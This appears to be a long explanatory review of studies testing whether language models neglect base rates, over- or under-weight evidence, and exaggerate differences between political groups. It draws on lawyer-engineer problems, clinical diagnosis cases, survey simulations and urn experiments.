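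When Li and Rui changed the word "indicate" in the prompt to "compute", GPT-4o worked through Bayes' rule and gave 95% and 67%. The geometric mean of those odds is 6.2, about twice the figure from its original answers. If 6.2 is closer to what the model has learned about coding and computer scientists, its original answers put too little weight on the description, with c at about 0.6. The model could have made up a convenient figure for the calculation, so this is only weak evidence against exaggeration.

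Reasoning models, with their chains of thought, may behave more like GPT-4o did after the wording changed, but Li and Rui's experiments predate them.

### The Adam test

The "unstructured" test gives the models no numbers. It describes Adam, a quiet and intelligent graduate student who likes puzzles, is curious about plants and loves animals. In separate prompts, Li and Rui asked five models how common three fields of study were among American graduate students, how likely Adam was to be in each field, and how similar he was to a typical student in it. They also asked how probable the description was if Adam was in the field and if he was in a different one. GPT-4o gave these average answers when the prompt listed all three fields.

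| Field | Share of students | Probability for Adam | Similarity (0 to 1) | Description, if in this field | Description, if in a different field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture and veterinary science | 4% | 62% | 0.90 | 75% | 74% |
| Business | 20% | 9% | 0.26 | 14% | 13% |
| Computer science | 13% | 24% | 0.58 | 39% | 38% |

Li and Rui argue that the last two columns are almost equal, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the description is worthless as evidence by the model's own estimates. The probability that Adam studies agriculture should then stay near 4%. All five models put it between 53% and 65%, and their answers closely followed the similarity ratings.

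This argument depends on the figures in the last column, which cannot be right. Students outside agriculture include those in business, at 14%, and computer science, at 39%, so an average of 74% outside agriculture would require the description to fit every student in all the remaining fields. An average of 13% outside business would require it to fit only about 4% of those same students. GPT-4o seems to have rated the field named in the question, as if the word "different" were not there. A love of animals is surely some evidence that a student is a future vet.

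Leaving out the last column gives a fairer test. Agriculture has a fifth as many students as business by GPT-4o's estimate, and the description is 5.4 times as probable in agriculture (75% against 14%). Bayes' rule therefore makes the two fields about equally likely for Adam, but GPT-4o favoured agriculture by 7 to 1. Bayes' rule puts agriculture behind computer science, at 0.6 to 1, but GPT-4o put it ahead, at 2.6 to 1. In both comparisons, GPT-4o's odds are a little higher than the likelihood ratio alone, as if the sizes of the fields hardly mattered.

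So Li and Rui's conclusion about base rates is probably still right, although the numbers are questionable. It is hard to believe that 75% of agriculture students fit a description this specific. GPT-4o's figures in that column have a correlation of 0.97 with its similarity ratings, so they may really be similarity ratings. The negative correlation that Li and Rui report between the base rates and the models' answers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is based on one description and three fields, and they wrote the description to fit the rarest field.

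For 62% to be correct, the description would have to be about 39 times as common among agriculture students as among everyone else. That ratio seems too high, but the test cannot show whether the model neglected the base rate, gave the description too much weight or overestimated how distinctive such students are. The test also doesn't address the economists' version of representativeness. Li and Rui aimed for a description that was "representative but not diagnostic", which is possible if representativeness means similarity but contradictory under the formula of Bordalo and colleagues, which defines representativeness as the likelihood ratio.

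### Jack again

Another experiment from the same period appears to contradict the Jason test. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models 16 classic questions from psychology and economics, including the lawyer-engineer problem with the original description of Jack. They asked each question 100 times and classified each answer as rational, human-like or other. Their four most advanced large models answered the problem about Jack as follows.

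| Model | Rational | Human-like | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 10% | 90% |

GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B had prior weights of 0.43 or less with the stereotyped versions of Jason, yet here they were rational every time. One reason may be that Bini and colleagues put both versions of the problem in the same prompt, first with 70 engineers and then with 30. They told the model to treat the two separately, but repeating the description with only the base rate changed is a strong hint that the base rate matters. Li and Rui's models saw only one base rate per conversation.

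The scoring may also matter. Bini and colleagues call an answer rational if it matches that of someone with rational beliefs, but there is no single such answer when the likelihood ratio of Jack's description is unknown. Bayes' rule requires only that the odds under the two base rates differ by a factor of 5.44. A model could meet this requirement by answering 70% and 30%, which would give no weight to the carpentry and the mathematical puzzles.

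Bini and colleagues also tested older and smaller models, which did worse across the ten questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

### Recognition or reasoning

A third possible reason is that Jack is famous. Psychologists have discussed him in print for fifty years, while Jason was new in 2024, so a model could have learned from its training text that the base rate is the point of Jack's problem. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. A better test would give the same model descriptions of Jack and of a newly invented man, each with one base rate per prompt and with both in the same prompt.

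The question about the night attack is a version of a well-known problem about a taxi accident, in which 15% of the city's taxis are blue and a witness is right 80% of the time. Li and Rui replaced the taxis with tall people, and in other versions with black people or men, but kept the numbers, so the answer is still 41%. A model that noticed the pattern could therefore recall the answer. Recall was evidently not easy, since GPT-3.5 got the height version right only 2% of the time, but different numbers would have made a better test.

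Models can still get a famous problem wrong, though. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, asked GPT-4, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard about Steve, the shy and tidy man from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article. Steve is as famous as Jack, but all three chatbots said he was most likely a librarian. Talboy and Fuller treat all five professions as equally likely, which is also wrong, because the professions differ greatly in size. The problem about Steve contains no numbers. With Jack, the models may have recognised a type of exercise, with percentages to put into a formula, more than the particular puzzle. Li and Rui think so too, and suspect that training on worked mathematics problems taught the models to use formulas, while training on human preferences taught them to judge by similarity.

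A model can also come close to Bayes' rule because the problem is too easy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. Their answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their own stated numbers, as people's had been in an earlier experiment. But in at least 99% of trials the models said that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which made the base rate irrelevant. The order of the questions still affected the answers. Claude gave 100% in all 210 conversations that first asked what share of doctors and nurses perform surgery, but typically 95% when that question came last.

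### Measuring the stereotype

Researchers can separate neglect of the base rate from exaggeration of the description only with new problems in which the strength of the description is known. *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, by Beucler, Purcell and colleagues, presents a collection that partly meets this need. Each item names two groups and one adjective, such as nurses, politicians and "kind". GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 rated, from 0 to 100, how well each of 66 adjectives fits a typical member of each of 58 groups. The strength of the stereotype is the logarithm of the ratio between the adjective's ratings for the two groups. Combining every adjective with every pair of groups gives 109,098 items.

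GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.88 with the average ratings of 50 people. Beucler and colleagues then gave 151 other people 240 problems each, with base rates from 50 in 1,000 to 950 in 1,000. Each increase of one in the logarithm multiplied the odds that people chose the stereotyped group by about 3.5.

They also found that the stereotypes used in earlier research problems varied widely in strength. In 88 items from a 2015 collection, the ratio of the ratings ran from 1.02, for a "helpful" consultant or aerobics instructor, to 8.8, for a "loud" high-school coach or librarian. An experimenter who treats all the stereotypes as equally strong could mistake the effect of a weak one for good use of the base rate.

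Even a likelihood ratio of 8.8 is small compared with the base rates that psychologists often use. At that ratio, a loud person in a room of 995 librarians and 5 coaches has about a 4% chance of being a coach. With 996 lawyers and 4 engineers, Jack's description would need a likelihood ratio above 249 to make "engineer" the better guess, but most people choose it anyway. When base rates are this extreme, we can tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the precise likelihood ratio, but not whether the person gave the description too much weight or the base rate too little.

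With this collection, a researcher could vary the base rate and the stereotype separately and estimate how much weight a language model gives each. But the evidence weight would be measured relative to the stereotype, not the facts. Beucler and colleagues told the models to reproduce common social perceptions, even unfounded ones, and a rating of 80 for "nerdy" does not mean 80% of programmers are nerdy. If people already exaggerate the difference between programmers and builders, the ratio of the ratings will include that exaggeration.

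*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but its main results combine base-rate problems with tests of anchoring, sunk costs and preference for the status quo, so they don't show how the models handle base rates alone.

### Medical tests

Researchers have measured how often many medical tests are right, but the problems about Jack and Jason have no such measurements. The textbook medical problem is to work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. Talboy and Fuller gave it to chatbots in March and August 2023. ChatGPT-3.5 solved it with Bayes' rule in March but got it wrong in August, and Bard did the reverse. GPT-4, which they tested only in August, got it right.

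Talboy and Fuller then removed the numbers from the problem but still asked for a numerical answer. Both GPT models gave 10%, which Talboy and Fuller call the base rate, and Bard gave 80%, the share of cancers that the test detects. The expected answer was 7.7%, which is inconsistent with a 10% base rate because a positive result from a useful test cannot make cancer less likely. The safest reading is that the chatbots applied a formula when the prompt contained numbers and gave a single familiar percentage when it did not.

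*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on more realistic cases. It took five cases from an earlier survey of 553 American clinicians and gave each to the model 100 times in October 2023. Four describe a patient, and the fifth is an abstract question about a hypothetical test. The table compares the median answers with reference values from medical research.

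| Case | Stage | Reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Before the test | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
| | After a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| | After a negative result | 10–19% | 25% | 50% |
| Breast cancer | Before the test | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| | After a positive result | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| | After a negative result | under 0.05% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | Before the test | 1–4% | 3% | 10% |
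| | After a positive result | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| | After a negative result | 0.4–3% | 5% | 5% |
| Urinary tract infection | Before the test | 0–1% | 26% | 20% |
| | After a positive result | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| | After a negative result | 0–0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| Hypothetical test | After a positive result | 2% | 2% | 95% |
| | After a negative result | 0% | 0% | 5% |

GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before the test and after a negative result in every case. After a positive result, it was more accurate in two cases, about as accurate in two and less accurate in one. It did best on the hypothetical test, where the typical clinician was wrong by 93 percentage points. As in Li and Rui's experiments, the model was excellent on statistical exercises but much less reliable on questions that described a person. It did worse than the clinicians in one case because it missed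 an error in the question that some of them caught. The question called the condition a urinary tract infection, but the patient only had harmless bacteria in the urine.

We can also use these figures to estimate the weight given to the evidence, which the lawyer-engineer design cannot measure. That design varies the base rate and keeps the evidence fixed, so the evidence cancels. Here the patient stays the same and the test result varies. If we divide the odds of disease after a positive result by the odds after a negative one, the prior and its weight cancel, leaving a ratio that depends only on the evidence. As before, we divide the logarithm of this ratio by the logarithm of the reference ratio to get the evidence weight.

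| Case | Reference ratio | GPT-4 | Clinicians | GPT-4's evidence weight | Clinicians' evidence weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | about 8 | 57 | 19 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 4–5 | 42 | 44 | 2.3–2.7 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Breast cancer | at least 60 | 43 | 19 | below 1 | below 1 |

The infection case and the hypothetical test are excluded because their reference values include zero. In the pneumonia and ischaemia cases, GPT-4 and the clinicians both reacted to the result as if the test were far more informative than it is. The Jason test could not detect this exaggeration. Base-rate neglect cannot explain it, because the prior cancels out. For breast cancer, where the test is strong evidence, both reacted too little. This is the pattern Augenblick and colleagues found with playing cards. A judge who exaggerated all evidence, as in the diagnostic expectations model, would have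 overreacted to the mammogram too.

These ratios come from only three cases and were calculated from medians, not from each run's own answers. GPT-4 may also have weighed the evidence properly but believed that the tests were more accurate than they are. Rodman and colleagues did not ask it how often each test detects the disease or gives a false alarm, so we can't distinguish this error from misweighing the evidence. GPT-4 may have made a different error in the ischaemia case, because its median estimate rose from 3% to 5% after a negative result. Its 69% after a positive result could be an estimate of how often the test detects the disease, which is the mistake Bard made with the mammogram.

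Researchers who rerun such cases on current models should record the direction of each error. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) includes a 1-to-5 scale for how well a model revises a diagnosis when new evidence arrives. A model gets a 2 whether it substantially overreacts to the evidence or gives it too little weight.

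## Exaggerated differences between groups

Political surveys record what the members of each group think. When a language model guesses where Republicans stand on a question that thousands of them have answered, we can measure its error directly. We can't tell whether a model exaggerates in Jack's case, because nobody knows how many engineers really fit his description. The survey prompt also names the group, so base rates don't matter. The survey questions are therefore a more direct test of representativeness than the puzzles about Jack and Jason.

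### The kernel-of-truth equation

If stereotypes have a kernel of truth, as representativeness predicts, they exaggerate real differences, most of all in distinctive traits. For answers on a numbered scale, Bordalo and colleagues derive an approximation that works best when the two groups are similar:

believed mean of a group = (1 + gamma) × its true mean − gamma × the other group's true mean

Suppose conservatives average 5 on a seven-point scale and liberals average 3. With a gamma of 0.25, the believed mean for conservatives is 1.25 × 5 − 0.25 × 3, or 5.5. For liberals it is 2.5, so the believed gap is 3 points, while the true gap is 2. In general, the gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2 × gamma. If the groups don't differ, the equation predicts that people won't imagine a difference.

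Bordalo and colleagues tested this on two sets of human data. In one, people guessed how a "typical" liberal or conservative would answer 45 moral questions. In the other, people placed the two main American parties on ten political issues, most of them over many years. People overestimated the gap between the groups in 109 of 111 comparisons. As the equation predicts, their beliefs about each group also depended on the other group's true position.

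A second equation tests distinctiveness itself:

believed mean of conservatives = true mean + epsilon × (ratio − 1)

The ratio is the share of conservatives who chose answers at the conservative end of the scale, divided by the share of liberals who did. Across issues, people's errors grew with this ratio. For example, they guessed almost exactly how conservatives would respond to the claim that killing a human being can never be right (2.90 on a six-point scale, against a true 2.99), where strong disagreement was both the most distinctive conservative answer and the most common. But they greatly underestimated how much conservatives value caring for the weak (3.15 against 4.21), where the distinctive answers were not the most common.

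### Model guesses about Republicans and Democrats

Jeoung and colleagues put similar questions to six models from 2023 and 2024. They used ten issues from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, along with a moral questionnaire that 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats had answered. The models answered each question 20 times. For the election survey, the researchers could compare where each party's supporters placed themselves with where people and the models placed the parties. The table gives their average estimates of gamma and epsilon, listing epsilon for Republicans and then Democrats.

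| | Gamma, election survey | Gamma, moral questions | Epsilon, election survey | Epsilon, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | −0.08 / 3.37 | 0.99 / 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 | 1.50 / 2.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 | 1.32 / 4.00 | 0.80 / 1.54 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 | −0.84 / 2.18 | 0.32 / 1.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 | 0.59 / 0.92 | −0.46 / 2.10 |
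| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.99 | 1.14 / 1.26 |
| People | 0.44 | – | – | – |

Every model had a higher average gamma than people on the election survey. But these averages are unreliable, because gamma here uses only the guesses about Republicans, and dividing by a tiny true gap can make it very large. People's average of 0.44 comes almost entirely from two issues, women's role (3.26) and abortion (1.40), and their average on the other eight is about zero. The epsilon figures are even less reliable. GPT-4's average epsilon for Republicans on the election survey is negative, although its published values for the ten issues are all positive.

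The gaps themselves are easier to interpret. The next table, calculated from the detailed results, shows how many points apart Republicans and Democrats were on the nine issues with a seven-point scale.

| Issue | Supporters' own answers | People's guesses | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's role | 0.27 | 0.79 | 2.60 | 1.85 |
| Rights of the accused | 0.49 | 0.72 | 3.05 | 2.55 |
| Urban unrest | 0.65 | 1.04 | 2.41 | 3.00 |
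| Defence spending | 1.01 | 1.49 | 2.60 | 3.05 |
| Aid to black Americans | 1.29 | 1.33 | 4.88 | 3.10 |
| Jobs and living standards | 1.45 | 1.88 | 4.85 | 3.90 |
| Government services | 1.55 | 1.94 | 4.70 | 4.00 |
| Liberal or conservative | 1.65 | 2.24 | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| Health insurance | 1.80 | 2.25 | 4.60 | 4.00 |
| Average | 1.13 | 1.52 | 3.70 | 3.27 |

People made the average gap about a third too large, while GPT-4 nearly tripled it. These errors imply a gamma of about 0.2 for people and 0.9 for GPT-4 under the kernel-of-truth equation. Most of GPT-4's exaggeration concerned Democrats, whom it placed 1.3 points too far left on average, compared with 0.8 points too far right for Republicans.

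### Parties and their supporters

The strongest objection to these results is that survey respondents are asked for a party's position, but their answers are compared with the positions of its supporters. A party may be more extreme than its voters, and a model that placed such a party correctly would appear to exaggerate.

The human guesses are a partial answer to this objection, because people were also placing the parties. If they were right on average, the true gap between the parties was 1.52 points, and GPT-4 still more than doubled it. But people may have underestimated the gap, since anyone who knows little about politics and puts both parties in the middle of the scale makes the average gap smaller. The comparison therefore shows that the models put the parties further apart than people did, but not who was closer to the truth.

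Other evidence suggests that the wording has little effect on people's answers. Bordalo and colleagues found that people exaggerated the gap by 0.66 points when asked about typical liberals and conservatives, and by 0.59 when asked about the parties, although the issues and scales were different. The prompts that Jeoung and colleagues list for the models also use "Republicans" and "Democrats", which could mean the parties' supporters. Their moral questions are more clearly about people, since they cover what Republicans or Democrats consider when deciding right and wrong. Five of the six models had a lower gamma on these questions than on the election survey, so some of the exaggeration on political issues may come from confusing parties with their supporters.

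The comparison between people and models is also less fair than it looks, because the prompts gave no year. The survey averages combine answers from many years, and the question about women's role ran from 1972 to 1998. A model may instead have described today's parties, which are further apart. The human guesses don't have this problem because they come from the same surveys as the supporters' answers.

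### Newer models as survey respondents

Later studies avoid the confusion over parties by asking a model to answer as one particular person. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 1.8 times the real gap for Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, two open models from 2026. It was 2.2 times the real gap for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which they tested in October 2026 on only one of the three surveys.

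So recent models still exaggerate differences between groups, even when compared with the right benchmark. On the 2024 General Social Survey, where dates should matter much less, the ratios were 1.4 for Qwen3.8 and 1.6 for Gemma 4. GPT-4's ratio in the older data was much higher, at 2.9, but the questions and the task were also different. The simulated members of each party were also too similar to one another. GPT-6.1-Sol's answers varied within a party less than half as much as real people's.

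In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found the same tendency in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60–69% in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% in the simulations. The larger models were no better than the small one.

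Chen and colleagues also report that the models made gaps between groups two to four times too large. That figure is probably too high, because they simulated only about 100 respondents per question but took the human figures from the full surveys. In small samples, chance alone widens the gap between the highest and lowest groups, though it could not turn 1.5% into 67%.

Not every study finds exaggeration. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that on half of its questions, the models produced claims agreeing with the survey statement regardless of the demographic profile in the prompt. This would make groups look too similar. A model that caricatures a group can also still be more accurate than people. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans care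 about buying green products, while a chatbot playing a Republican was much closer to the truth.

### Distinctive traits or extreme positions

A model can exaggerate the difference between two groups without representativeness, which means overweighting a group's most distinctive answer. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats agree with a statement. A model that always gives each group's majority answer overweights the most common answer and turns a gap of 20 percentage points into one of 100.

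Defence spending can separate representativeness from a preference for the common answer, because the most common Republican answer was 4, the middle of the scale, while the most distinctive was 6. GPT-4 placed Republicans at 6.05, which fits representativeness better. But it also placed them at or very near 6 on four other issues, and Democrats at or near 2 on six of the nine issues, so it may have used a stock position for each party.

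Jeoung and colleagues compare two issues to see whether distinctiveness matters. They note that the models exaggerated the Republican position more on defence, where the most distinctive and most common Republican answers differ, than on the liberal-conservative scale, where both are 6. GPT-4's error was 1.36 points on defence and 0.89 on the liberal-conservative scale. But it gave almost the same answer to both questions, so its errors differ because real Republicans averaged 4.69 on defence and 5.11 on the scale. The epsilon equation, moreover, predicts more exaggeration on the liberal-conservative scale, because the published figures imply that the two most distinctively Republican answers were nearly six times as common among Republicans as among Democrats on that scale, but only about twice as common on defence.

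The positive values of epsilon also do not establish that the models' errors grow with distinctiveness. Jeoung and colleagues calculated epsilon separately for each issue by dividing the error by the ratio minus one, so any exaggeration of a real difference gives a positive epsilon. Bordalo and colleagues instead tested whether issues with higher ratios had larger errors, and the models still have to be tested this way.

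The gaps in the second table don't fit the kernel-of-truth equation well either. It predicts that a model multiplies every true gap by the same number, but GPT-4 multiplied the gap on women's role by nearly seven and the gap on health insurance by 2.2. Its answers look more like the true gap plus about two points. People's guesses on these nine issues also look more like the true gap plus a fixed amount, about 0.4 points. We would expect this pattern if both parties were more extreme than their supporters by a similar amount on every issue, or if the guesses relied on a general picture of the parties.

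In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) come closer to testing whether models exaggerate differences between groups only when a real difference exists. They asked people what they saw in inkblots and abstract paintings, then asked others to predict what members of various groups would see. They gave the same tasks to GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B, two small models from 2024. To measure how different the groups' answers were, they had a model guess which group each set of words came from.

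When GPT-4o mini did the guessing, it correctly identified Republicans and Democrats from their own answers 49% of the time, no better than chance. It was right 65% of the time when guessing from people's predictions about the two parties and 90% when guessing from its own predictions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people exaggerate weak tendencies, while the models' stereotypes have no basis in what the groups really see. If so, these stereotypes lack the kernel of truth that representativeness requires.

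The contrast with people may be less sharp than that, since people also predicted differences between groups that barely differed. The instructions encouraged this by falsely stating that research had found significant differences between the groups. A model may also be unusually good at recognising its own stereotypes, although Llama could also separate GPT-4o mini's predictions 84% of the time.

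None of these studies of newer models relates error size to the trait's likelihood ratio or changes the comparison group while keeping the question the same. A researcher could do both with survey data. To change the comparison group, for example, they could ask a model about Republicans alongside Democrats in one prompt and alongside libertarians in another.

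## How much weight models put on priors and evidence

Nobody knows exactly how much a description of Jack or Jason should change a careful judge's probability estimate. But when balls are drawn from a cage, a researcher can calculate the true likelihood ratio, compare a model's answer with the correct one, and estimate separately how much weight the model puts on the prior and on the evidence.

### Two cages of balls

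In the 1990s Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether ran an experiment of this kind with students in California and Wisconsin. Cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B held three of each. The experimenter told the students which numbers on a die would select cage A, then rolled the die out of sight. He drew six balls from the selected cage, putting each back before drawing the next, and the students said which cage they thought the balls came from.

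Each N ball is 4/3 times as probable from cage A as from cage B, and each G ball is 2/3 times as probable. Drawing three of each gives a likelihood ratio of 0.70. If cage A had a 70% chance of being selected, the prior odds of 7 to 3 become 1.64 to 1, so the probability of cage A is still 62%. But cage B contains three N and three G balls, so a student who judged by resemblance would choose B.

Charles Holt and Angela Smith (2009) asked people for a probability instead of a choice. They used one cup with two thirds light marbles and another with one third, base rates of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, and up to four marbles drawn from the cup. To reward honest answers, they then picked a random number between 0% and 100%. If it was below the stated probability of cup A, the participant won a prize if the cup was A. Otherwise, the participant won the prize with a probability equal to the random number.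 Someone who believes 70% but says 50% has a lower chance of winning whenever the number falls between the two. If the number is 60%, for example, they get a 60% chance of the prize instead of 70%.

In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed both sets of human data and gave the same trials to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the main ChatGPT models of 2022 to 2024. The prompts followed the original instructions and let the models write out their reasoning. The economists also varied the temperature from 0.01 to 1.2 to stand in for differences between people.

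### Decision efficiency

Their main measure is decision efficiency:

efficiency = chance of naming the correct cage / chance of naming it under Bayes' rule

The measure penalises choosing the less probable option more heavily when the two probabilities are further apart. If the probability of cage A is 51%, someone who says B is right 49% of the time, almost as often as someone who says A. If the probability of A is 90%, someone who says B is right only 10% of the time. Accuracy, the share of choices that agree with Bayes' rule, counts these two mistakes equally. For the cups, Mu and colleagues assume that people would choose whichever cup they thought more probable.

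| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cages (Wisconsin): efficiency | 84.9% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Cages (Wisconsin): accuracy | 59.4% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 81.9% |
| Cups: efficiency | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Cups: accuracy | 58.1% | 84.0% | 98.2% | 87.4% |

In a smaller test, o1, an early reasoning model, came close to 100%.

These scores are harder to interpret than they look because poor rules also get high scores. The next table shows what some simple rules would score with the Wisconsin cages if the four base rates (30%, 40%, 60% and 70%) were equally common.

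| Rule | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 100% |
| Both weights doubled (b = 2, c = 2) | 100% |
| Diagnostic, theta = 0.5 (b = 1, c = 1.5) | 99% |
| Base-rate neglect (b = 0.5, c = 1) | 99% |
| Ignores the base rate (b = 0) | 95% |
| Ignores the balls (c = 0) | 92% |
| Tosses a coin | 71% |

Mu and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's low scores to its neglect of the prior. That can be only part of the explanation, because a judge who ignored the prior but weighed the evidence from the balls correctly would score 95%. With the cups, GPT-3.5 scored 75%, not much better than tossing a coin would. The correct probabilities explained only 0.7% of the variation in the probabilities it gave there, compared with 64% for people and 88% for GPT-4o.

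Even a score of 99% does not rule out exaggeration. The diagnostic judge and the judge who neglects base rates make the choices Bayes' rule implies except in the two closest cases, where the correct probability is 48% or 51%. Doubling both weights changes no choices, because it pushes every probability further from 50% without moving any across it. Mu and colleagues also make this point, and prove that only correct beliefs lead to the best decision whatever the stakes. Suppose an action is worth taking only if the probability of cage A is above 85%. With a base rate of 40% and six N balls, the correct probability is 79%, but the diagnostic judge puts it at 90% and acts when he shouldn't.

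### The weights behind people's answers

Mu and colleagues therefore also estimated the weights in Grether's equation, adding a term for random error and a constant for any preference between the cages. For the California students as a whole, the evidence weight was 2.38 and the prior weight was 1.86. The next table splits the students into groups with similar behaviour. The Wisconsin figures come from an earlier version of Mu and colleagues' paper.

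| Students | Share of students | Evidence weight (c) | Prior weight (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 51% | 3.43 | 1.58 |
| | 29% | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| | 20% | 0.99 | 1.43 |
| Wisconsin | 44% | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| | 32% | 1.48 | 1.40 |
| | 24% | 1.25 | 2.27 |

About half the students gave more weight to the evidence (c) than to the prior (b), which Mu and colleagues call representativeness. This label covers both over-inference and base-rate neglect, and choices are a poor way to tell them apart. Choices show only the ratio of the two weights unless students make random errors. In that case, the economists have to estimate the size of the weights from how quickly mistakes disappear as the evidence gets stronger, so the results depend on what they assume about the errors. The estimates are also imprecise. For the 32% of Wisconsin students with nearly equal weights, the evidence weight of 1.48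 has a standard error of 1.91.

The human results look different when people write down probabilities, which show the size of the weights more directly. Among the 22 people in Holt and Smith's laboratory experiment, 45% had weights statistically indistinguishable from one, although their answers were noisy. The other 55% gave more weight to the prior than to the evidence, and their answers were too close to 50%. They were still slightly more efficient than the first group (97% against 95%) because they made fewer random errors. In an online version, 62% leaned towards the prior and 38% towards the evidence. So people don't generally exaggerate evidence of this kind when they have to state a probability.

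### The weights behind the models' answers

Mu and colleagues show the models' weights only in graphs, but the earlier version also describes them in words. In the cage experiment, GPT-3.5 gave much more weight to the evidence than to the prior, GPT-4 gave more weight to the prior, and GPT-4o weighted them about equally. In the cups experiment, GPT-4 gave more weight to the evidence. But the probabilities fitted to its answers were too high when the correct figure was below 70% and too low when it was above, which is the opposite of exaggeration. GPT-4o's typical answers were almost exactly right.

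Results from GPT-4o also show that choices reveal little about the size of the weights. When Mu and colleagues estimated its beliefs from its choices between cages, they got an almost flat line, as if neither the die nor the balls made much difference to it. But its written probabilities for the cups followed Bayes' rule closely. The two results probably differ because the choice-based method cannot distinguish a judge with very small weights from one with correct weights who sometimes chooses at random.

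So GPT-4o's written answers are the best evidence on exaggeration here, and they show hardly any. Its remaining errors were mostly random. In the noisier of its two groups of runs, a typical error would turn a correct answer of 50% into 60% or 40%. That group's average temperature was 0.75, about twice that of the other group, whose answers had almost no error. In the noisier GPT-3.5 runs, a typical error would turn 50% into 94% or 6%.

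### Errors in the written reasoning

The models' written reasoning helps explain these differences. Mu and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, grade 500 responses from each model in the cage experiment.

| Error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prior | 82.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Ignores the evidence | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Miscalculates the likelihoods | 70.0% | 67.8% | 13.6% |
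| Wrong posterior | 98.4% | 72.0% | 21.8% |
| Final choice contradicts the reasoning | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Final choice disagrees with Bayes' rule | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |

GPT-3.5 typically only compared the balls with the contents of each cage. GPT-4 usually set up the problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. It still chose the right cage in most of those cases, because a wrong posterior often falls on the correct side of 50%.

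GPT-4o sometimes calculated the posterior correctly but then chose the wrong cage. In one response it calculated the probability of cage A as 2,612,736/4,200,459 (62%) but answered B. This happened mainly when it left the result as a fraction. A human grader who checked 50 responses found such contradictions in 14% of them, so o3-mini probably missed some. A person who saw only the final answers could easily mistake these errors for a bias in weighing evidence.

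Drawing balls from urns is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recognised the problem type. Mu and colleagues partly tested this by replacing the cages and balls with ponds and fish, in 100 trials for each model. Accuracy hardly changed for GPT-4o (94% with cages and 92% with ponds) or GPT-4 (85% and 83%). For GPT-3.5 it was 63% and 69%, which is not a significant difference. The models evidently did not depend on the familiar wording, but the new prompts still contained every number needed for the formula.

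### Coin flips without a calculation

Researchers can use token probabilities to measure a model's expectations without letting it write out a calculation. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that small open models assigned to "heads" and "tails" as the next word after texts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". The models, all from 2023 and 2024, included Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2.

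Every model started with a bias towards heads, and stating the base rate did little to correct it. Models without fine-tuning generally gave heads a probability of about 60–80%, no matter how often the text said the coin landed on heads. Versions fine-tuned to follow instructions did somewhat better, especially when the stated rate was 0% or 100%.

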